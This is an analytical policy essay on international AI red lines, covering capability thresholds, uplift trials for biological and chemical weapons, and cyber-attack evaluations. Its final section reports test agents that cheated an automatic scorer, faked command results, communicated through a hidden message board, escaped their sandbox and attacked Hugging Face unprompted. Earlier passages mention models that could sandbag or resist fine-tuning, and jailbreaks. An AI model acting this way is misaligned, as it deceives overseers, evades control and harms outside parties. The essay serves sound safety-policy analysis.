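As a baseline for a new model, testers could use internet searches and textbooks or the AI models people already have. The second comparison is more realistic, but Raman and colleagues warn that it lets risk build up. If a rule lets each new model raise a novice's chance of success by a tenth over the last one, ten releases in a row could multiply the chance by 2.6 without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed baseline without AI avoids this, but it will become harder to establish as people build AI into ordinary work. Jackson and colleagues expect that testers may eventually have to recruit volunteers and take their AI tools away to find out what people can do without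 them.

Testers then need something to measure. A benchmark, a standard set of questions, is quick and cheap. Red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model at length, costs more but is more accurate. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not. Raman and colleagues suggest starting with benchmarks and moving to red-teaming if the scores are worrying. An uplift study fits the Beijing phrase most closely because the phrase concerns what people can do with AI, not what the AI knows. The study could measure the share of novices who write a workable laboratory plan for a harmless stand-in organism.

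The drafters can now replace "substantially" with a number. Raman and colleagues define a substantial increase as one that is more than merely detectable. A large enough study can detect a trivial effect, and a rule that punished any detectable effect would discourage developers from running sensitive tests. The number should be an absolute increase rather than a relative one. As Koessler and colleagues note, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The drafters might choose an increase of 10 percentage points. If 5 in 100 novices succeed without the model, the threshold would be reached when 15 in 100 succeed with it.

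A safety margin sets the trigger below that level, because tests are imprecise and a model can improve after testing when users give it better tools. Raman and colleagues propose that if the feared level is a human expert's, the threshold for an open-weight model could be halfway to it. They would also set the threshold for self-replication several levels below the point at which a model can replicate itself. Koessler and colleagues want a larger margin for harm that is more serious and harder to reverse. In the example, the drafters could require action at 5 points instead of 10.

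The last decisions are who tests, when they test, and what happens afterwards. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted developers to produce the basic risk model and outsiders to challenge it. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not also audit it. The participants generally thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new type of attack, should prompt a fresh assessment regardless of the schedule. Governments have mostly not settled what should happen after a test. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the official evaluation bodies in their twenty jurisdictions can act on its findings, and that only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations.

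The finished rule might bar developers from releasing a model if, in a trial run by the national AI institute, at least 5 more novices in every 100 can write a workable plan for the stand-in organism with the model than with internet searches and textbooks. The institute would repeat the trial after every major upgrade, and a model that failed would stay unreleased until the institute approved its safeguards.

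Two institutes could apply this rule and get the same answer. But it is much narrower than the original phrase, because it leaves out experts, chemical weapons and everything that happens after the plan is written. Each of these would go untested without its own rule.

### A worked example

The numbers in the rule above are arbitrary. The following example uses only invented figures to show how a drafter might derive such numbers from a risk threshold.

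Suppose that terrorists attempt a biological attack once every two years. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success kills 100,000 people.

expected deaths per year = 0.5 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 500

If governments decide to tolerate no more than 600 expected deaths, the limit is reached when an attacker's chance of success rises from 1% to 1.2%, because 0.5 × 0.012 × 100,000 = 600. A model therefore reaches the threshold if it raises that chance by 0.2 percentage points.

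To detect so small a rise, testers would need an enormous trial. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group, one with the model and one without:

people per group = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' success rates and d is the difference between those rates. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. With p at 1.1% and d at 0.2 percentage points, each group needs about 43,500 people. No institute could recruit that many people or would let them try to make a real weapon.

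Testers would have to study one stage of the task instead. Suppose an attacker must first design a workable weapon and then make and release it, with a 10% chance of success at each stage. The overall chance is still 1%. If the model helps only with the design, expected deaths reach 600 a year when the chance of a workable design rises from 10% to 12%. Detecting that rise still takes about 3,900 people per group. A more practical trial, with 100 people per group, would reliably detect only a rise to about 25% or more. At 25%, expected deaths would be 1,250 a year, more than twice what governments had agreed to tolerate.

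The calculation also assumes that the model gives no help with the second stage. Jackson and colleagues think such assumptions are rarely justified, because a model that is good at one part of a harmful task tends to be good at the others. If the chance of success rises to 12% at both stages, expected deaths are 720, but testers who studied only the design stage would report 600. Accounting for such links quickly becomes difficult as a risk model grows, because five uncertain quantities form 10 pairs that might be connected, and ten form 45.

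Changing the other inputs makes even more difference. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people instead of 100,000, the tolerance of 600 deaths allows the chance of success to rise to 12%, ten times the earlier threshold. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an attack that has never happened. A company eager to release its model could pick the more convenient estimate, and nobody could prove that estimate wrong. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each stage, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that none of them estimates the overall risk.

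Risk modellers have better methods than multiplying three numbers. In one approach that Jackson and colleagues describe, experts look at a model's benchmark scores and estimate how much it would help with each step of an attack. A computer then runs the calculation many times with different plausible values, which produces a range of expected damage instead of a single figure. The range shows the uncertainty better, but it still depends on the experts' estimates. Nobody can check a model of AI-assisted pandemics against past records, as insurers can with flood models, and waiting for such records would mean waiting for the disasters the model is meant to help prevent.

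The tolerance of 600 deaths is a moral and political choice, and more data would not settle it. It allows an attack that kills 100,000 people about once every 167 years. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Those limits are not directly comparable to the invented limit of 600 deaths, because they apply to particular activities or installations and it covers attacks anywhere in the world. But their range shows how little regulators agree even where they have decades of experience. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should make this choice, since companies do not bear most of the harm.

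They also conclude that, until risk estimates become more reliable, a risk threshold should inform a decision but not determine it. The example supports this conclusion. A calculation like this one helps identify which assumptions matter most, but the resulting capability threshold is still a judgement, only partly constrained by the arithmetic.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

A test can go wrong by passing a model that is over the line (a missed alarm) or failing one that is under it (a false alarm). Making the test stricter reduces missed alarms but increases false alarms.

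Whether a model passes can depend on how an agreement treats uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points of uplift, and a trial produces an estimate of 6 with a plausible range from 1 to 11. The model passes if testers compare the estimate with the limit, but fails if they use the top of the range. Raman and colleagues describe both options and recommend a larger study when the range includes the limit. If the larger study also produces an estimate of 6, but with a range from 3 to 9, the model passes under either option.

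In August 2026, OpenAI took an approach similar to using the top of the range. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still called the evidence preliminary, so a rule that required proof of danger would not yet have applied to Astra.

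A false alarm delays a useful product, while a missed alarm on biological weapons could lead to many thousands of deaths, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid one missed alarm. Some nuclear regulators build this preference into their limits. Under the Dutch limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people as another must be 100 times less likely.

False alarms are still a problem, especially when dangerous models are rare. Suppose an institute tests 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous, and its test correctly classifies 90% of both dangerous and safe models. It will probably flag both dangerous ones, but it will also flag about 10 of the 98 safe ones, so most of its alarms will be false. Developers would soon treat the test as a nuisance, and governments might stop enforcing it. A second, more thorough test of the flagged models would remove most of these false alarms.

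### Why a test may understate a model's ability

Testers see what a model did under their conditions, but attackers may find conditions under which it can do more. An institute might have two weeks to test a model, while users have years with it. Raman and colleagues recommend giving testers a version that does not refuse requests and having them make the improvements an attacker could foreseeably make. This means connecting the model to software tools for cyberattacks, and fine-tuning it (training it further) on specialist material for biology.

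Even a diligent tester can miss an ability. Fine-tuning fails if the training material is poor, and an advanced model might resist it or deliberately underperform. Testers also tend to examine one model at a time, so they could miss dangerous abilities that appear only when an attacker combines several. Raman and colleagues cite research in which open-source models working together did better on various tasks than single models fine-tuned for them.

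Tests can also overstate danger, as when a model does well on a benchmark because its developers prepared it for that benchmark. Overstatement and understatement do not cancel out predictably. Understatement is the more serious problem for an agreement meant to prevent irreversible harm, which is another reason for a wide safety margin.

### With or without safeguards

Suppose 3 in 100 novices succeed without a model, 30 succeed with it when testers have switched off its refusals, and 4 succeed with the public version. Under the 5-point rule, the model fails when tested with its refusals off and passes when tested in its public version.

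Raman and colleagues argue that at least some thresholds should ignore safeguards. Users can get round most refusals with carefully worded requests, known as jailbreaks, so the figure of 4 holds only until somebody publishes one that works. Anyone able to fine-tune a model can also remove its refusals.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI first compares a model's capabilities with two levels, High and Critical, and then considers safeguards. It does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

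This two-stage approach seems right. The measurement without safeguards determines whether the developer has to act, and the measurement with them shows whether it has done enough. An agreement that used only the first measurement would ban a model that nobody outside the company can misuse. If it used only the second, a developer could avoid all scrutiny of a dangerous model by training it to refuse. Only the first measurement counts for a model that is open-weight or has been stolen.

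### How current thresholds compare

Companies and governments have taken some of the steps from phrase to test, but rarely all of them.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and announced stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cyberattacks "pretty vague" and objects that it requires a model to automate attacks, when a model might greatly help human attackers before it could automate anything. The post also says it is very unclear how much assurance about safeguards would be enough. In May 2026 the company added OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to OpenAI (2026), the new document explains how the company's practices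 fit Californian law and the EU's code of practice, and the older framework remains the foundation.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Google DeepMind (2025) defined these levels more precisely and committed the company to deciding explicitly whether a model's risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. Anthropic's policy matches particular capabilities with particular safeguards. When Raman and colleagues reviewed it in early 2025, its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerned help for non-experts. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

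The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 sets two lines for each danger: a yellow line that serves as an early warning, and a red line that marks a risk nobody should accept. Many industries use a similar pair of limits. An activity must stop if its risk is above the upper limit. If the risk is between the two limits, the operator must reduce it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

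The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers should set thresholds but leaves the levels to them. It calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are.

| Framework | What triggers action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025, with an addition in 2026) | High or Critical capability | At High, no release until safeguards are sufficient; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
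| Google DeepMind (updated April 2026) | Critical capability levels, with tracked levels in some domains | Safety and security measures, and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic (as of early 2025) | For weapons, significant help to non-experts | Stronger safeguards matched to the capability |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | A yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk | At yellow, stronger safeguards and controlled release; at red, suspension of development or release |
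| EU code of practice | Risk tiers that each developer defines | The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and does not proceed if it is not |

The frameworks all tie a level of danger to a response, but the levels themselves are hard to compare. One company could rate its model High while another places its own below the threshold, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the models or the definitions differed. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* accept that the companies' definitions would need to be harmonised and strengthened before they could serve as international limits.

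### Whether rough thresholds are good enough

Jackson and colleagues find that the definitions in use are "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". They argue that one example, "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, identifies the right danger but is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

Raman and colleagues come closest to defending rough thresholds. They call for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because evidence is scarce and waiting for more could mean acting after the harm has occurred. Their own proposals are rough too. They would treat a model as intolerably risky if it is "substantially more useful" than existing sources for planning and carrying out an attack with weapons of mass destruction. They also give an example of how to make another threshold more exact, but leave the percentages as x, y and z for others to fill in. They combine this roughness with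 caution, and would set a threshold lower when they are unsure where it belongs than when they have good data.

Numbers can also give false confidence. Participants in the workshop doubted that more detailed risk models are worth having when the data are poor, because small changes in a guess can then produce large changes in the result. They also observed that any risk model covers only some of the ways harm could happen, so its estimate is probably too low. This matters little when choosing which safeguard to adopt first, but a great deal when the estimate is used to decide whether an AI model is safe to release. The participants favoured building several risk models on different assumptions and seeing where they agree.

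Qualitative thresholds are probably adequate for a company that sincerely wants to police itself, since its staff can settle doubtful cases by discussion. They work much less well between rival states, because each will suspect the other of interpreting a word like "substantially" to suit its own developers. Rough wording would still settle extreme cases, such as a model that lets most novices succeed or one that helps nobody. But capabilities usually improve gradually from one model to the next, so the first model to raise doubts about compliance is likely to be a borderline case, and the parties will need a number to decide it.

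## AI help with weapons of mass destruction

Nearly every list of proposed red lines includes AI help with weapons of mass destruction, mainly because the possible harm is so great. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. Deliberate attacks with disease are very rare because most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do seldom have the expertise and money to build a biological weapon. An AI model that supplied the expertise would remove part of that protection.

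Rival governments also share an interest in preventing AI from helping people build these weapons, because hardly any state wants a terrorist group to have them, and almost every state has joined the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are a smaller part of the problem because they require fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply. Research on AI uplift has focused mostly on biology and much less on chemistry.

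### What the weapons conventions leave open

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does the same for chemical weapons and also forbids their use. Both define a weapon largely by its purpose, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe or chemical for medical research but not for an attack.

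Both conventions also restrict assistance. Under the biological convention, a state must not help other states or international organisations make the weapons, and it must prevent anyone on its territory from making them. The chemical convention is broader, because it bars a state from helping anyone and requires it to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do.

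Suppose a man with a chemistry degree asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and it tells him. If he acts on the advice, he breaks a law that the Chemical Weapons Convention obliged his country to pass. It is much less clear whether the developer has broken the law, because it did not know him or want this to happen, and criminal laws against assisting a crime usually require knowledge or intent. His government's duty to prevent such weapons arguably extends to regulating chatbots. But neither this convention nor the Biological Weapons Convention mentions AI, limits how much a model may help, or requires anyone to test a model before release. An international red line could add such rules.

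### What the laboratory trial found

In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the *New York Times* that several products had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The experts' transcripts cannot settle this dispute, because an answer that alarms an expert may still be one that a novice could not act on or could have found elsewhere.

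Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, compared novices with and without AI help in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies normally use to block dangerous requests.

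Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed beforehand had also expected the models to more than double the success rate. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

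The models seem to have helped a little with parts of the work. Among people with models, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or a large benefit. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

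The trial is a good test of the numerical threshold in the earlier example, a rule that requires action at 5 percentage points of uplift. The trial's best estimate is a fall of 1.4 points, and a rough calculation from the same counts gives a plausible range from 9 points lower to 6 points higher. The models would therefore pass if regulators used the best estimate but fail if they used the top of the range. Reliably detecting a rise of 5 points at such low success rates would take about 530 people in each group, seven times as many as took part.

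Such trials are also slow. This one required four people's full attention for more than a year (METR, 2026), and the research organisation METR puts its cost at $1.9 million. METR considers the cost manageable, since one leading written benchmark cost $2.9 million, and expects later trials to be quicker. But the results of this trial came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and they describe models from mid-2025.

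Whether the result still holds depends on why the novices failed. They may have failed because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only through practice. If so, better chatbots may not help much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation. With colleagues at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, they went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one of the tasks.

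The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked for that task, and 12 of them (41%) completed it. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, which made the low completion rate look like a failure of practical skill. The lower count suggests that bad advice from the models caused part of the failure. However, the 29 may also have been the more able participants, so correct advice might not have helped the others as much.

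Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Some SecureBio scientists, including Mak, go further. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

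### Why developers rate the danger higher

As a precaution, OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology and chemistry since July 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

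Anthropic uses a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. According to MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the company's findings, a model reaches the higher threshold when a well-resourced team could use it in place of extremely specialised experts. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as over the lower threshold but not the higher one, and gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5.

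The judgement about novel weapons is getting harder. In June 2026 Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. To test Mythos 5.2, the company had teams of specialists work on difficult research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's work scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached the higher threshold. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but asks what score would have changed it, a question that a government trying to enforce such a threshold would also have to ask.

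These ratings are compatible with the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues looked for proof that the models help and did not find it, whereas the companies asked whether they could be sure that their models do not help. The trial's range is too wide to give them that assurance, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The 2026 ratings also concern newer models, and Anthropic's higher threshold concerns specialists.

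Much of the developers' evidence comes from work that people do at a desk, where AI models have a far larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI models also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But there were only 57 participants, and 10 of them did all the written tests.

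Planning a weapon is still some way short of making one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory and uses the term "real uplift" only for practical skill that a person gains. Few developers had measured even the planning stage with human volunteers. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only Anthropic, among seven companies, as having done so, with groups of 8 to 10 people who spent up to two days writing a plan.

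The companies are probably right to act on this evidence, since missing a real danger would be far worse than raising a false alarm. An agreement between states needs more than this, because if the trigger is that a developer "cannot rule out" a danger, a careful company will reach it long before a careless one with an equally capable model, because it has looked harder. The parties would therefore need to agree on the tests a developer must pass before it can claim to have ruled the danger out.

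### What the chemical weapons organisation recommends

Fifteen experts from 14 member states wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and the European Union helped pay for the group's work, and China hosted one of its meetings. Governments that compete over AI can evidently still cooperate on this subject.

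The experts found that AI tools already help chemists design molecules and plan how to make them, and that the same tools could reduce the skill and time needed for misuse. Some suppliers barely check who their users are. Customers can also run experiments over the internet in automated laboratories. Authorities have traditionally looked for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, but someone who works entirely through such services may never buy any.

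Half of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, such as processing states' declarations or training inspectors. On misuse, the experts want the organisation to keep a list of companies that sell AI chemistry tools, warn those companies about the risks, and develop a set of warning signs for national authorities. They mention stronger measures only as possibilities, such as having suppliers verify their users, screen out attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment.

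The experts acknowledge that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though they think it could contribute to certification standards. Member states would have to agree to give it a larger role before it could enforce a red line. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable organisation, even though most of the evidence on uplift concerns biology. InterAcademy Partnership (2024) held a trial run of a scientific advisory body for that convention, with AI as the subject, but the participants did not try to produce recommendations.

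### Medicine, secrecy and specialised models

The knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon also helps people develop vaccines, so strict safeguards will block many honest scientists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because so many had stopped harmless requests, but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version, but still blocks most biology research tasks.

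Verified access reduces this drawback. Organisations can apply to Anthropic for Mythos, which has looser safeguards than Fable, and a red line could allow such schemes everywhere. They would work less well for researchers without a well-known employer, and credentials do not guarantee good intentions. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development, so verified users still need some monitoring. Medical research would still suffer some delay, but this seems acceptable if the restrictions apply only to the most dangerous work and applications are decided quickly.

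A government that publishes a realistic test in full may teach attackers what the test is meant to keep from them, and publishing the results would show thieves which model is worth stealing. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to assess the risks before they published. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with some passages removed. An agreement could likewise make the threshold and the type of task public, and restrict the questions and detailed results to accredited testers.

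But the more a government keeps secret, the less other governments can check. MCNAIR, for example, could assess only the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. Harmless stand-in tasks are the best way around this problem, because testers from rival countries could run them together without learning anything useful for a weapon. The testers would have to accept some doubt about whether success at a stand-in task predicts success at the real one.

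Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute may not cover specialised biological models, which design proteins or genetic sequences and often need far less computing power than a leading chatbot. SFist gives the example of Evo, which the Stanford researcher Brian Hie used to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. Hie said newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer but could also create new toxins.

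Biological design tools used to require specialist users. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that general-purpose AI agents can now do some of the design work themselves, which makes the tools available to more people and lets experts try many more designs. SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, however, reports that agents can operate protein design tools but use them inconsistently.

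A red line can cover both general-purpose agents and specialised tools if it limits the help a person receives, whatever kind of model provides it. Testers would then have to examine each agent together with the specialised tools it can use. There are too many combinations to test them all, and a university that releases a small biological model could not afford a trial costing nearly $2 million. Testers would have to start with a cheap screening test and run a fuller study only on systems that fail it. Tools that are already public would remain available, so the rule would mainly affect new ones.

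### The case for a first agreement

This threat is a good candidate for a first agreement because the harm would be severe, rival states share an interest in preventing it, and relevant treaties already exist. The red line could also be fairly clear if it covered help with known biological and chemical weapons for people with basic technical training, since OpenAI and Anthropic already use similar ideas. The weak point is testing, as the best trial so far could not have determined whether a model had crossed a threshold of 5 percentage points.

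Leading developers already treat their models as having reached this level, so a ban on the capability itself would put OpenAI and Anthropic in breach from the first day, and the US government would be unlikely to sign it. A ban on releasing such a model without adequate safeguards is more realistic. Written tests could trigger the duty to add safeguards, and a developer that considered its model harmless could pay for a laboratory trial to show it. Inspectors would also need to check that the safeguards stay on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) shows how large a gap in coverage can be, even at a company that has such filters.

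A company that runs its model on its own computers could comply with this rule by adding filters and checking its users. The developer of an open-weight model could do neither after publication, so it would have to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model or keep the model unpublished. Open-weight models are therefore likely to be the hardest part of the negotiation, even among governments that agree completely about the weapons.

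## Cyberattacks carried out by AI systems

Almost every government has renounced biological weapons, but many use cyber weapons, so a red line on AI cyberattacks starts with less support than one on biological weapons. Its scope also depends on whether a person or the AI system decides to attack.

In an assisted attack, a human attacker uses an AI system for part of the work. For example, a criminal has a chatbot write the message that tricks a hospital clerk into revealing a password, and does the rest himself. In an ordered attack, the criminal tells an AI agent to steal the hospital's patient records, and the agent carries out the attack on its own. In an unprompted attack, an agent with some other task breaks into a stranger's computers because this seems to help with the task. Assisted and ordered attacks are misuse, while an unprompted attack can be a loss of control.

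Refusals and identity checks can stop cyberattacks that a person requests, whether the AI system would assist with the attack or carry it out itself. They do much less to prevent attacks that an AI system starts on its own.

The Beijing line covers both ordered and unprompted attacks, because the AI system carries out the steps itself in each case. The London rule on testing and delayed release would restrain an unprompted attack only by temporarily keeping the model off the market. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives examples of all three kinds of attack without separating them. The Athens participants approached the subject indirectly.

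| Proposal | Assisted attacks | Ordered attacks | Unprompted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2024 | Not covered | Covered if the damage is serious | Covered if the damage is serious |
| London 2026 | Covered if the thresholds count help to people | Covered by testing and delay | Covered only after release |
| *Global Call* (examples) | Large-scale theft of login details by novices | Attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure | Covered if the developer releases the agent without control |
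| Athens Roundtable 2025 | Not covered | Limits on access to sensitive data | A ban on hidden communication |

### What ten attempts can show

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models carry out cyberattacks when instructed to. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

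The institute then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation was also undefended and focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

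If an agreement set its threshold at a 50% chance of finishing the 32-step attack, the April version would appear to be below it and the May version above it. Ten attempts are too few to establish either.

An exact 95% interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a 7% success rate would succeed 3 or more times in only about 2.5% of sets of 10 attempts, and a model with a 65% rate would succeed 3 or fewer times equally rarely. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%. Both intervals include 50%.

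A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed 3 or fewer times in about 17% of ten-attempt tests, and 6 or more times in about 38%. The whole confidence interval would be above 50% only with 9 or 10 successes, and below it only with 0 or 1. Even 60 successes in 100 attempts would leave the lower end slightly under 50%. Testers would need roughly 200 attempts to have about an 80% chance of showing that a model with a true rate of 60% is over the threshold.

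The newer version's higher score on this attack could be due to chance. If two equally able models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, the split would be six to three or more uneven, in either direction, about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed the second simulation, which the earlier version could not, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

Negotiators could avoid arguments about statistics by writing a count into the rule, so that a model fails the test if it completes the attack in 5 or more of 10 attempts. However, a model with a true success rate of 60% would still pass about 17% of the time. If its developer could run the 10-attempt test three times and submit the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 42%. The rule would therefore have to fix the number of attempts and count all of them. Testers could also use the average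 number of steps completed, which would give more information per attempt, but a model that always stalled just before the takeover would then look almost as dangerous as one that succeeded.

Any threshold will also become outdated quickly. AISI separately estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

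These estimates are rough. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the human time for most tasks is an estimate. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited its computing power to well below what an attacker might use, so these tasks can no longer measure the best models properly. But AISI found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, in METR's results for software engineering. If task length kept doubling every 4.7 months during a two-year negotiation, models could complete tasks about 34 times as long at the end as at the start. AISI is building harder simulations with active defences, and an agreement would need such tests in reserve from the start.

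### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Developers use Hugging Face's platform to share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which models have to exploit flaws in software to retrieve a hidden answer. It had reduced the models' refusals so that the test would show their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how both restrictions failed. During training in May, agents had begun using an internal service as an improvised message board, and some had reached the internet.

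An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. When the service broke down in early July, the managers who handled the problem either did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance. Staff rebuilt the service, the tests resumed, and within days the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

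The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately faked the recorded result of a command, though the cases the investigators saw were easy to notice.

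The test seems to have encouraged the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because a published description of the test indicated that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" before returning to finding a solution.

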